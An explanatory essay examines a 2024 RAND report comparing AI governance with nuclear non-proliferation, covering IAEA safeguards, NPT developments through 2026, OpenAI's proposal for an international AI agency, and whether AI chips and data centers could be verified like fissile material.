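# Nuclear governance in RAND's 2024 report on historical analogues for AI

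## The RAND report and the nuclear rules it draws on

Nuclear governance is the set of treaties, inspections, export controls and national laws that governments have used since 1945 to try to keep nuclear weapons from spreading while letting countries use nuclear energy peacefully. Its central institution is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that states do not divert it to weapons. In 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that a similar international body should oversee the development of artificial intelligence.

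Michael J. D. Vermeer examined that suggestion and some alternatives to it in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report published on 19 August 2024 by RAND, an American nonprofit that researches public policy. The report compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer uses "AI" to mean only generative AI, the systems that produce text, images or code on request. He concludes that parts of the nuclear model may suit AI if it turns out to be dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical things that governments can control.

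Vermeer chose the four cases mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from them. Altman had pointed to the IAEA, the signatories of a statement that Mozilla published wanted openness and broad access, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had called for a pause of the kind biologists once adopted. Testing comparisons that people actually make is sensible, but cases chosen this way are not a sample from which to infer what sort of governance usually works. The histories are also short. The nuclear one fills about six pages and omits much of what a reader needs in order to judge it, including the physics.

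### Why fissile material is the hard step

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, chiefly highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium is unsuitable because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb requires, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a state must separate them by their tiny difference in mass, which takes large, costly plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), calls the shortage of weapon-usable material the main constraint on building nuclear weapons.

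Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90 percent or more. Most of the work of enrichment is done at the lower levels. One kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 143 kilograms of natural uranium, 20 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent, 1.7 kilograms at 60 percent, or 1.1 kilograms at 90 percent. Nearly all the unwanted isotope has therefore been removed by the time uranium reaches 60 percent. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators reconfigure it, so enrichment is a clear example of a "dual-use" technology, one with both peaceful and military applications.

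Plutonium offers a second route. Reactors produce it when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the spent fuel. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. The rest of the system depends on the fact that either route requires a few kinds of large industrial plant and produces a heavy metal that can be weighed.

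### Atoms for Peace, the treaty and the supplier clubs

The United States at first hoped to keep nuclear technology to itself, but that hope ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control, also failed. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which an international agency would hold nuclear material and help countries with civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA grew out of this proposal, but it never became the major holder of uranium that Eisenhower had described. It focused mainly on technical assistance and inspection.

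The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) turned the exchange into a general bargain. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept them for the time being and agreed in Article VI to pursue negotiations on disarmament. All other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA checks. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Article VI sets no deadline, and states without nuclear weapons have complained about this ever since. The treaty has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

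Vermeer briefly lists narrower arrangements that governments made alongside the treaty. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Members agree on what they will sell and on what conditions. The Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 sets similar rules for exporting rockets that would carry a warhead. From 1991 the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons and material in the former Soviet Union. A 1963 treaty confined tests to underground sites, and the comprehensive test ban of 1996 has never entered into force.

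### How safeguards work

Vermeer writes that nonproliferation efforts came to focus on physical things that governments can monitor and control, but does not describe a procedure for verifying that a state keeps to the rules. The IAEA's verification procedure is called safeguards, and an "IAEA for AI" would need some counterpart to it.

A state without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. It also gives the agency the design of each facility, starting when it decides to build. Full accounting starts once uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, so it doesn't cover ore in a mine.

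Then comes bookkeeping. Inspectors count fuel assemblies and containers, measure what is in them and compare the results with the operator's records and the state's reports. For each area of a plant and each accounting period they work out a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The amount of material unaccounted for should be zero in a store of sealed fuel rods, but it rarely is in a plant that handles powders, liquids or gas, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the pipes. Someone can exploit this by diverting a little material at a time, which the IAEA calls "protracted diversion" in its 2022 safeguards glossary. The glossary also lists cruder methods, including dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site for the length of an inspection.

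Seals and cameras guard against such tricks. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records what happens between visits, so inspectors don't have to remeasure everything each time. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". If that continuity is lost, someone has to rebuild the account from the beginning.

According to the IAEA's overview, inspectors on routine visits may go only to agreed "strategic points" through which nuclear material should flow, although some visits are unannounced. The agency can seek a special inspection if a state's explanations do not satisfy it. Each state is responsible for protecting its nuclear material from theft.

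All of this tests whether a state's declaration is correct, but does much less to test whether it is complete. In the early 1990s, inspectors discovered nuclear work at undeclared sites in states with full agreements, most notably in Iraq. The remedy was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a second agreement that states may choose to sign. It extends inspectors' access to the whole fuel cycle, from mines to waste, and to every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours when they are already at the site, and may take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of unreported material.

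The IAEA draws conclusions about each state every year. In 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International, 190 states were under safeguards. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use for 75 states, well under half the total, even though the system is nearly seventy years old. For 61 other states with the protocol, it could reach that conclusion only for the material they had declared.

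The IAEA judges how much missing nuclear material should raise an alarm by the "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It also uses the "conversion time", an estimate of how long a state that had prepared everything else would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
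|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from a pure compound; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Uranium at 20% enrichment or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, as Al-Monitor (2025) reported. If the whole stock was at 60 percent, it contained 440.9 × 0.60, or about 264.5 kilograms of uranium-235. Dividing by 25 gives at most 10.6 significant quantities, since some of the stock may have been less enriched. The stock was uranium hexafluoride, a pure compound, so its conversion time is one to three weeks. The same weight of ordinary reactor fuel at 5 percent would contain 22 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of one significant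 quantity, and its conversion time would be months.

These figures determine how often the IAEA inspects. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. That is longer than the conversion time, so a state with everything else in place could in principle finish the metal before the loss was detected. The quantities are open to dispute. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the agency adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it cannot afford, so member states treat a technical threshold as a political question.

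### Nuclear law inside the United States

International safeguards monitor states, while national law governs what a company may do with a reactor. American practice in this area changed considerably over three decades.

Congress began by creating a state monopoly through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material and related "processes and technical information of any kind". It also barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses. President Harry Truman spoke of Americans as "trustees of this new force". Vermeer uses the Act as a warning because belief in an American monopoly persisted for years after the monopoly ended.

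The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the only domestic statute Vermeer discusses, and Congress replaced it in 1954. The new Atomic Energy Act let private companies build, own and run reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, and it let the government share civilian technology with countries that signed cooperation agreements. The government kept ownership of the fissile material until 1964. The Commission now had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and critics thought it promoted nuclear power at the expense of safety. Congress abolished the Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Licensing and safety went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, and research, promotion and weapons production went to an agency that the Department of Energy later absorbed.

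The omission matters because private firms build the leading AI models, as private utilities run most American power reactors. A regulator that licenses companies is therefore a much closer parallel for AI than a commission that owns everything.

### The record, and where it stands in late 2026

Vermeer calls the results of nonproliferation mixed. The danger of nuclear war remains, the established powers are modernizing their arsenals, Russia has threatened to use tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and North Korea has built a nuclear force. But Vermeer also lists "unequivocal successes". Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. President John F. Kennedy feared that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Dozens of countries could have built or acquired them, but only ten ever did, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Nonproliferation also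 did not stop peaceful nuclear power from spreading.

"Unequivocal" is too strong. The first two successes are counts, and Vermeer offers no argument about what produced them. Deterrence may explain why nobody has used the bomb since 1945, and American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany may explain why several capable countries never built one. Neither explanation depends on inspections. The spread of civilian nuclear power under inspection is better evidence for the rules themselves, because governments designed them to permit it. But Vermeer also judges that Atoms for Peace probably sped up proliferation, even as it produced many of the most important elements of today's regime.

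As of December 2026, no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and no eleventh state has tested or announced one. But the institutions that govern nuclear weapons are in worse shape than when Vermeer wrote the report.

Parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review it. Their latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The immediate obstacle was a line stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the American delegation insisted on keeping the line, while Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped a condemnation of the attacks on its nuclear sites.

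Observers disagree about why the 11th NPT Review Conference deadlocked. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and concludes that these conferences should stop focusing on such issues. Chatham House, in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), also blames the five recognized nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. The drafting history supports Chatham House. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five disagreed about nearly everything else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. A compromise on Iran would have left the disarmament half of the treaty's bargain as weak as before. The treaty remains in force whether or not a conference agrees on a document, and the parties will review it again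 in 2031.

Iran is the harder case because the inspections themselves have failed there. The IAEA has had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not said what became of the highly enriched uranium from the worked example, and that the only inspections in the latest quarter took place at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

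The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect and faults the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Vermeer defines a governance failure as a widely regretted outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. Iran's case fits that definition whether the breach was its refusal to admit inspectors or the bombing of sites under safeguards. Although uranium is a physical asset, inspectors lost track of it within days of losing access. The IAEA can report a refusal to its board and to the UN Security Council, but it has no means of its own to force entry.

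The IAEA's routine verification work continues elsewhere. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 countries, operated almost 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

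## What the report says carries over to AI

Scholars were discussing the IAEA as a model for governing AI by 2019, as Hatz records in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Vermeer takes up OpenAI's version, which is more detailed than his account of it. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set it out in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023. They expected the world to eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future AI far more capable than human-level AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The threshold might be based on capability or on resources such as compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models.

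The three proposed starting gradually, with voluntary steps by companies followed by rules in individual countries. They thought that tracking compute and energy use could do much to make the agency workable. Companies and open-source projects would need no licence or audit for models well below the threshold, and each country would decide for itself matters such as what an AI may say.

Two weeks later, Altman repeated the suggestion while visiting the United Arab Emirates, according to Euronews' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023). Vermeer cites a news story about those remarks rather than OpenAI's own text, which may be why he never discusses the threshold or tracking energy use.

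Altman raised the idea again at a Dubai summit in February 2024, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI CEO warns that 'societal misalignments' could make AI dangerous*, and called for global standards at the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. In October, The Information reported in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* that he had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of that story, lists them as a body like the IAEA, a merger of the main AI laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop its rivals. Altman leaned towards the first and opposed the third, but added that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to agree.

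Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that by 30 November Altman and Brockman wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. An inspector can count chips or read an electricity meter, but has to test a model to learn how capable it is. A limit on intelligence is therefore less like nuclear governance than a limit on compute would be.

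### The similarities and differences, and where they come from

Vermeer finds three similarities between AI and nuclear technology. Both are dual use, with military applications that people expect to give a strategic advantage. Both require very advanced technology and a high level of expertise to work at all. Some people also think either one could cause a global catastrophe or even threaten human existence.

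Vermeer also lists two differences. Military uses have dominated discussion of how to govern nuclear technology, while commercial uses have so far driven both AI development and the conversation about it. The end products also differ. For nuclear technology, he names fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems, which are physical things or events that governments can track. For AI, he names user interfaces, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which are all digital.

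Most of this list comes from one ten-page conference paper, Maas's *Two Lessons from Nuclear Arms Control* (2018). Vermeer cites it for the first two similarities and both differences. He also relies on it for the small number of states that have acquired nuclear weapons, the minor role of private parties in nuclear governance, and the idea that a shared wish to avoid certain dangers might bring even adversaries to an agreement. The warning in his conclusion that "half the lessons from history are wrong" is also from Maas.

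Writing about military AI, Maas argues against two common assumptions, that AI arms races are inevitable and that states will ignore calls for governance that conflict with their perceived interests. Maas cites nuclear history as evidence that states can slow, channel or even avert "horizontal" proliferation, the spread of weapons to more countries. Maas also argues that small communities of experts, if properly mobilized, can initiate arms control and so curb "vertical" proliferation, the build-up of weapons by states that already have them.

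Vermeer's subject is generative AI, most of which companies build to sell, so the borrowed claims need checking before anyone applies them. The claim about dual use carries over well enough. The claim about a high threshold is less certain, because Maas made the comparison four years before ChatGPT, in a paper about weapons, and Vermeer himself goes on to consider AI that has few barriers to entry. Vermeer also makes little use of the more hopeful half of Maas's argument. He mentions like-minded expert communities in his introduction, but in the nuclear case he describes states making the decisions, with little room for anyone else.

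In a later article, Maas added a third lesson, which Vermeer does not take up. Maas argued that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures to be expected in complex and tightly connected systems, so assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. This complicates the IAEA comparison, because safeguards are meant to catch a state that diverts material on purpose and would do nothing about an accident. OpenAI's proposed authority, which would test systems against safety standards, resembles a national reactor regulator at least as much as a safeguards inspectorate.

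Other researchers have found differences between AI and nuclear technology that Vermeer doesn't list. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, including Vermeer's. Besides noting that AI is digital and that private industry leads its development, the works stress that it is a general-purpose technology and is developing unusually fast. Speed is a serious omission from Vermeer's list, because the IAEA took forty years to get the Additional Protocol, its remedy for undeclared sites.

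### Four technologies, three scenarios

Vermeer rates his four historical cases on the characteristics he considers most relevant to governance:

| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risks to safety or security | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
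| Physical assets that can be controlled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The ratings for genetic engineering describe policy around 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for combining DNA from different organisms. Genetic engineering is rated "No" for dual use partly because Vermeer left biological weapons and synthetic biology out of the case.

Only nuclear technology gets a "Yes" in every row of the table, but the categories are broad. "Yes" under risks covers both nuclear war and a criminal's encrypted messages, although the scale of the danger is surely what would justify an international inspectorate. Dual use hardly distinguishes the cases, since even the Internet qualifies. The table also has no row for agreement about the risks, though Vermeer writes that effective governance depends partly on it.

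He builds three scenarios for AI from these characteristics. If AI is dangerous, expensive and tied to physical assets, he looks to nuclear governance as a model. If it poses minimal risks, he looks to the Internet. Governments would then fund promising research that lacks commercial backing, protect the public on matters such as privacy and biased decisions, and otherwise leave standards to private bodies.

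In the remaining scenario, AI is dangerous but easy to develop. Governments may then be tempted to impose strict controls. Vermeer warns against this by citing American controls on encryption, which harmed industry without keeping strong encryption from determined users. He prefers an approach closer to the governance of genetic engineering, in which researchers and trusted public bodies work out norms together. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology could help, and an international organization might follow the model of the World Health Organization.

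### The conditions on the nuclear model

Vermeer concludes that elements of nuclear governance may be useful for AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, is dual use, and involves physical assets that governments can monitor or control. If all parties also agree on the need to reduce certain risks, something like an IAEA for AI might help bring about responsible development and shared benefits.

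This claim has so many conditions that it is hard to refute, and it offers limited help to an official who wants to know whether they hold. Vermeer mostly does not say. He comes closest when he remarks that frontier models, the most capable ones, might share still more of the characteristics of nuclear technology.

One of Vermeer's conditions for the nuclear scenario is that dual use matters a great deal, by which he means that the government's interest in military advantage and human safety is very significant, especially compared with its interest in commercial benefits. This is much stricter than requiring both peaceful and military uses. It is also close to the opposite of the first difference he lists, that commercial uses have driven AI so far. By his own account, then, it is doubtful that AI met this condition in 2024.

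The physical and economic conditions are also too weak to distinguish a nuclear-style technology from others. Vermeer concedes in a footnote that they could describe automated vehicles just as well. Cars do not need an equivalent of the IAEA because a badly designed car cannot destroy a city. The argument must therefore depend mostly on the severity of the danger and agreement about it.

Hatz partly defends comparisons like this one. Many of the works in the review use the nuclear case in ways that don't require AI to resemble it closely. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, draw lessons from its failures, or use its boldest proposals to widen the range of policies that people will discuss. This defence covers Vermeer's warning against seeking a monopoly, which he draws from the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, but not his case for an IAEA for AI, because that would transfer an institution, and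 Hatz accepts that a direct transfer requires close similarity.

Vermeer adds that the new body should assure other nations that they can enjoy the broad benefits of AI without building their own AI research infrastructure, which might increase the risks for everyone. This offer is narrower than the NPT's, which has left many states with reactors and a few with enrichment plants. The change makes sense given Vermeer's view that Atoms for Peace probably sped up proliferation.

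Accepting the bargain would also be a bigger commitment for countries, because they would depend on a few foreign suppliers for a technology used throughout the economy. Vermeer does not say what would make the assurance credible. Hatz describes a fuller version of the bargain, O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which participating states would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stay out. Hatz also reports the objection that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality, a complaint critics have long made about the nuclear regime.

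### Two AI models against the same criteria

Vermeer's table has no column for AI. The ratings below apply his criteria to two examples, but he does not make these ratings himself. The first example is a frontier model that a company trains in a large data center. The second is a small open-weight model, whose published weights anyone can download and run on an ordinary computer.

| Characteristic | Frontier model, large data center | Small open-weight model, ordinary hardware |
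|---|---|---|
| Serious risks to safety or security | Yes, if those who fear catastrophe are right | Depends on what the model can do |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | No |
| Physical assets that can be controlled | Possibly: the building, its chips and its power supply | No |
| Scenario | Nuclear | Internet if harmless; genetic engineering, with encryption as a warning, if dangerous |

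Generative AI can fall under different scenarios, so there is no single answer to whether the nuclear model suits AI. Vermeer writes that AI is not a monolithic technology and that each historical model may help with some categories of it, provided that research and development can be separated by category.

That proviso may not hold. A company can spend heavily on training a model and then publish the weights, which lets other people use it without paying for its development. The barriers also fall with time. OpenAI's founders argued that superintelligence would be hard to stop partly because the cost of building it "decreases each year" and the number of builders is rising rapidly. If they are right, a capability that takes a large data center today may belong in the right-hand column within some years. A bomb maker, by contrast, still needs kilograms of fissile material, as in 1945.

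The right-hand column raises a second difficulty. A small AI model that turned out to be dangerous would score yes, yes, no and no, as encryption does, yet Vermeer recommends governing it like genetic engineering. Genetic engineers work with cell cultures and human subjects, and Vermeer himself counts the strict laws on handling these as a difference from AI. For AI, that leaves voluntary agreement among researchers, with nothing physical for regulators to inspect.

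Vermeer's third scenario, a model that is both cheap and dangerous, is still the report's most useful addition to OpenAI's 2023 proposal, which did not cover that case. OpenAI divided AI into systems above a threshold, which would need an international authority, and systems far below it, whose risks seemed comparable to those of other Internet technologies. These two categories correspond to Vermeer's first two scenarios.

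### What stands in for uranium, and for the power companies

The entry "Possibly" in the left-hand column obscures the largest gap in the nuclear comparison. Vermeer writes that the nuclear model will be less applicable if nobody finds physical assets for AI analogous to the nuclear ones, but he does not say in that passage whether AI chips are such an asset. He mentions American export controls on AI hardware in his introduction, and much later he warns that control may fail if people can build dangerous models on general-purpose hardware. A reader can infer that specialized chips are the obvious candidate, but Vermeer neither argues for them nor compares them with uranium. By contrast, OpenAI's May 2023 text named compute and energy as things to track.

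Vermeer's comparison of end products makes the gap harder to see. He compares fissile material, an ingredient of a weapon, with model weights, the finished product of AI training. Comparing ingredients on both sides would have matched uranium with chips and electricity from the start.

Private industry gets even less attention. Public-private partnership is one of the three themes Vermeer follows through his cases, and he calls such interaction unavoidable for the most important technologies. He draws a lesson about it from each of the other three histories, but for the nuclear one he notes only that private parties had little opportunity to take part. That is a fair description of arms control, but it leaves out the licensed power companies that run American reactors.

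The omission leaves open how OpenAI's proposed authority would inspect AI projects, most of which belong to companies. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, so an authority that followed its pattern would work only where national law already required those companies to declare what they were training and to let inspectors in.

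## Whether AI chips can be controlled like fissile material

Under Vermeer's test, the nuclear model applies less to AI if AI doesn't depend on a physical asset comparable to fissile material. His history of encryption describes what happened when the US government tried to control a technology that didn't depend on one.

### Encryption had no chokepoint

Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside the US government used encryption products. Then computer networks created a commercial need for them, and publicly funded academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research. It then told an engineering society that a symposium on cryptography would break arms-export rules, which brought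 bad press and hearings in Congress. In 1979 the NSA began discussing the matter openly with academics, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of research.

The agreement did not last. Over the next two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions and blocked exports of strong ones, except those that reserved a key for authorized requests. Meanwhile banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on encryption. In 1996 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. New legislation and free-speech lawsuits weakened the controls, and the government dismantled most of them within a few years.

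Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, but that the users the security agencies worried about most could still get it. There is some evidence that American software companies lost significant business to foreign rivals. The controls also made Americans less secure. To satisfy the rules, engineers had written weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and those options remained after the rules ended. They left a flaw in web encryption that became known in 2015, and contributed to other flaws, in a radio standard for public safety agencies, that became known in 2023.

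Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any system that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. The government could not stop the spread of open-source encryption, and he expects it might have similar trouble with open-source AI models. The warning fits published weights better than secret ones. Academics had already published the mathematics of public-key cryptography, whereas a company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell only access to the model.

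Encryption also ran on ordinary computers, so the government had no chokepoint (a scarce input or production step that everyone who wants the technology depends on). The largest AI models do need scarce machines, and the argument for a nuclear-style system rests mostly on this difference.

### Why chips look like a chokepoint

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make an argument about chips that Vermeer leaves out. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argue that data and algorithms are easy to copy, but compute comes from physical objects that governments can find, count and withhold. Two developers cannot use the same chip at the same time. When they wrote, a cluster of 20,000 leading chips drew more than 25 megawatts and needed a large building with heavy cooling. Such buildings have since grown, which makes them harder to hide. In *Largest AI data centers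 ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026.

The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow. Sastry and colleagues report that Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the advanced ones, and it relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, so by this measure the supply of AI chips is easier to control than that of nuclear equipment. Regulators could also leave most of the computer industry alone, since data center AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

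The comparison between chips and uranium is inexact. Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip does the processing, so it corresponds more closely to a centrifuge than to the uranium inside it, and a data center corresponds to an enrichment plant. The counterpart of the enriched uranium is then the trained model, which is a file. Published weights are ready to run, whereas someone with a published bomb design usually still needs the material to build a bomb. Controlling chips can therefore limit who makes a powerful model, but it does little to limit who uses one after its developer has released it.

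Chips are also harder than uranium to catch in transit because they give off no radiation for detectors at ports and borders to pick up.

### What inspectors could verify

A rule about chips is only useful if someone can check that countries are following it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked at how well nuclear inspectors have done this. Their record is good at declared sites, where no state is known to have tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. It is much worse at secret sites. Iran, Libya and Syria, like Iraq, built facilities that the IAEA did not notice under comprehensive safeguards alone. For AI, the corresponding danger is an undeclared data center.

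Baker considers one narrow kind of AI treaty, which would regulate only training runs that use very large numbers of specialized chips. The chips would carry a built-in means of verification, such as a log that reveals tampering. Baker expects objections about secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent, and argues that negotiators overcame objections at least as serious in the nuclear case:

- **Secrecy:** The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under the later New START treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design.
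- **Cost:** Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting data centers below or close to what states already accept for nuclear inspections.
- **Precedent:** The IAEA began with research reactors and widened its inspections over decades, so an AI inspectorate could also start small.

Baker's optimism depends on two preparations, which Baker calls "tall orders". Engineers must develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what companies do with them, and governments must set up a limited inspection system that they can expand later. Baker also concedes that states would probably tolerate less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they give AI security a lower priority. The fact that governments accepted a burden for nuclear security therefore does not show that they would accept it for AI.

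Three years later, the first preparation was still far from complete. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of twenty ways to monitor chips, verify claims about them or enforce rules on their use. The ratings are one author's reading of published research, so classified or proprietary work may be further ahead. Six of the methods show the pattern:

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness in April 2026 |
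|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centers | Which chips are there | Usable now |
| Monitoring electricity use | That a large computing site is running | Usable now, but only as a coarse check |
| Classifying work from cloud providers' data | That a customer is training AI | Usable now if the customer cooperates |
| Timing a chip's replies to distant servers | Roughly where the chip is | Near term |
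| Counting operations on the chip | How much compute a training run used | Needs research |
| Checking a training record | Whether a run took place as declared | Needs research |

The last method would work somewhat like an audit. During training, the developer would regularly save copies of the model's weights and record which data came next. An inspector could then rerun short stretches of the training from one saved copy and check whether the result matched the next. Researchers have proposed such protocols but have not yet made them provably secure or efficient enough for frontier models.

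An inspector today could count the chips in a building, much as IAEA inspectors count fuel assemblies, but could not independently confirm what the chips had computed. This is a serious weakness in the nuclear comparison, because anyone with the right instrument can measure a uranium sample's enrichment, while a chip keeps no comparable evidence of the models it has trained unless someone designs it to.

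Ansari does relax one requirement. The hardware only has to reveal tampering, as an IAEA seal does, not prevent it. Even a government with an advanced laboratory could not realistically alter thousands of chips one at a time, although it might corrupt a whole production run at the factory.

Time is the harder constraint. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years to develop verification features on chips, and another 4 years for enough of those chips to be in use. Work that began in 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. A few governments can insist on such features because chipmaking is concentrated. That concentration erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. These dates are guesses, but they leave little time for delay.

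### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the comparison would be flawed even with better verification, for three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology used across the whole economy, whereas the most important political use of nuclear technology is a weapon. Second, AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that a group of suppliers can reliably deny to others. Third, AI's strategic value, like that of engines or electricity, rises gradually as the technology improves, whereas even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

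Horowitz and Kahn overstate the second reason, since they themselves describe how few companies design and make advanced chips. Their evidence is that chips have been smuggled into China despite export controls, that Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equivalents, and that better algorithms can partly make up for weaker hardware. This shows that control over the chip supply is incomplete and may not last. Nuclear export controls have also been evaded, and several states learned to enrich uranium or separate plutonium in spite of them. Chips may be much harder to control than fissile material, but the difference is one of degree.

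Their point about gradual value is more damaging, because it affects how an inspectorate would work. The IAEA can organize its inspections around the significant quantity. AI has no such natural unit, so regulators would have to choose a threshold and defend it each time the technology changed. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might create a sharp divide between those who have it and those who don't, although they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. That exception matters because OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence.

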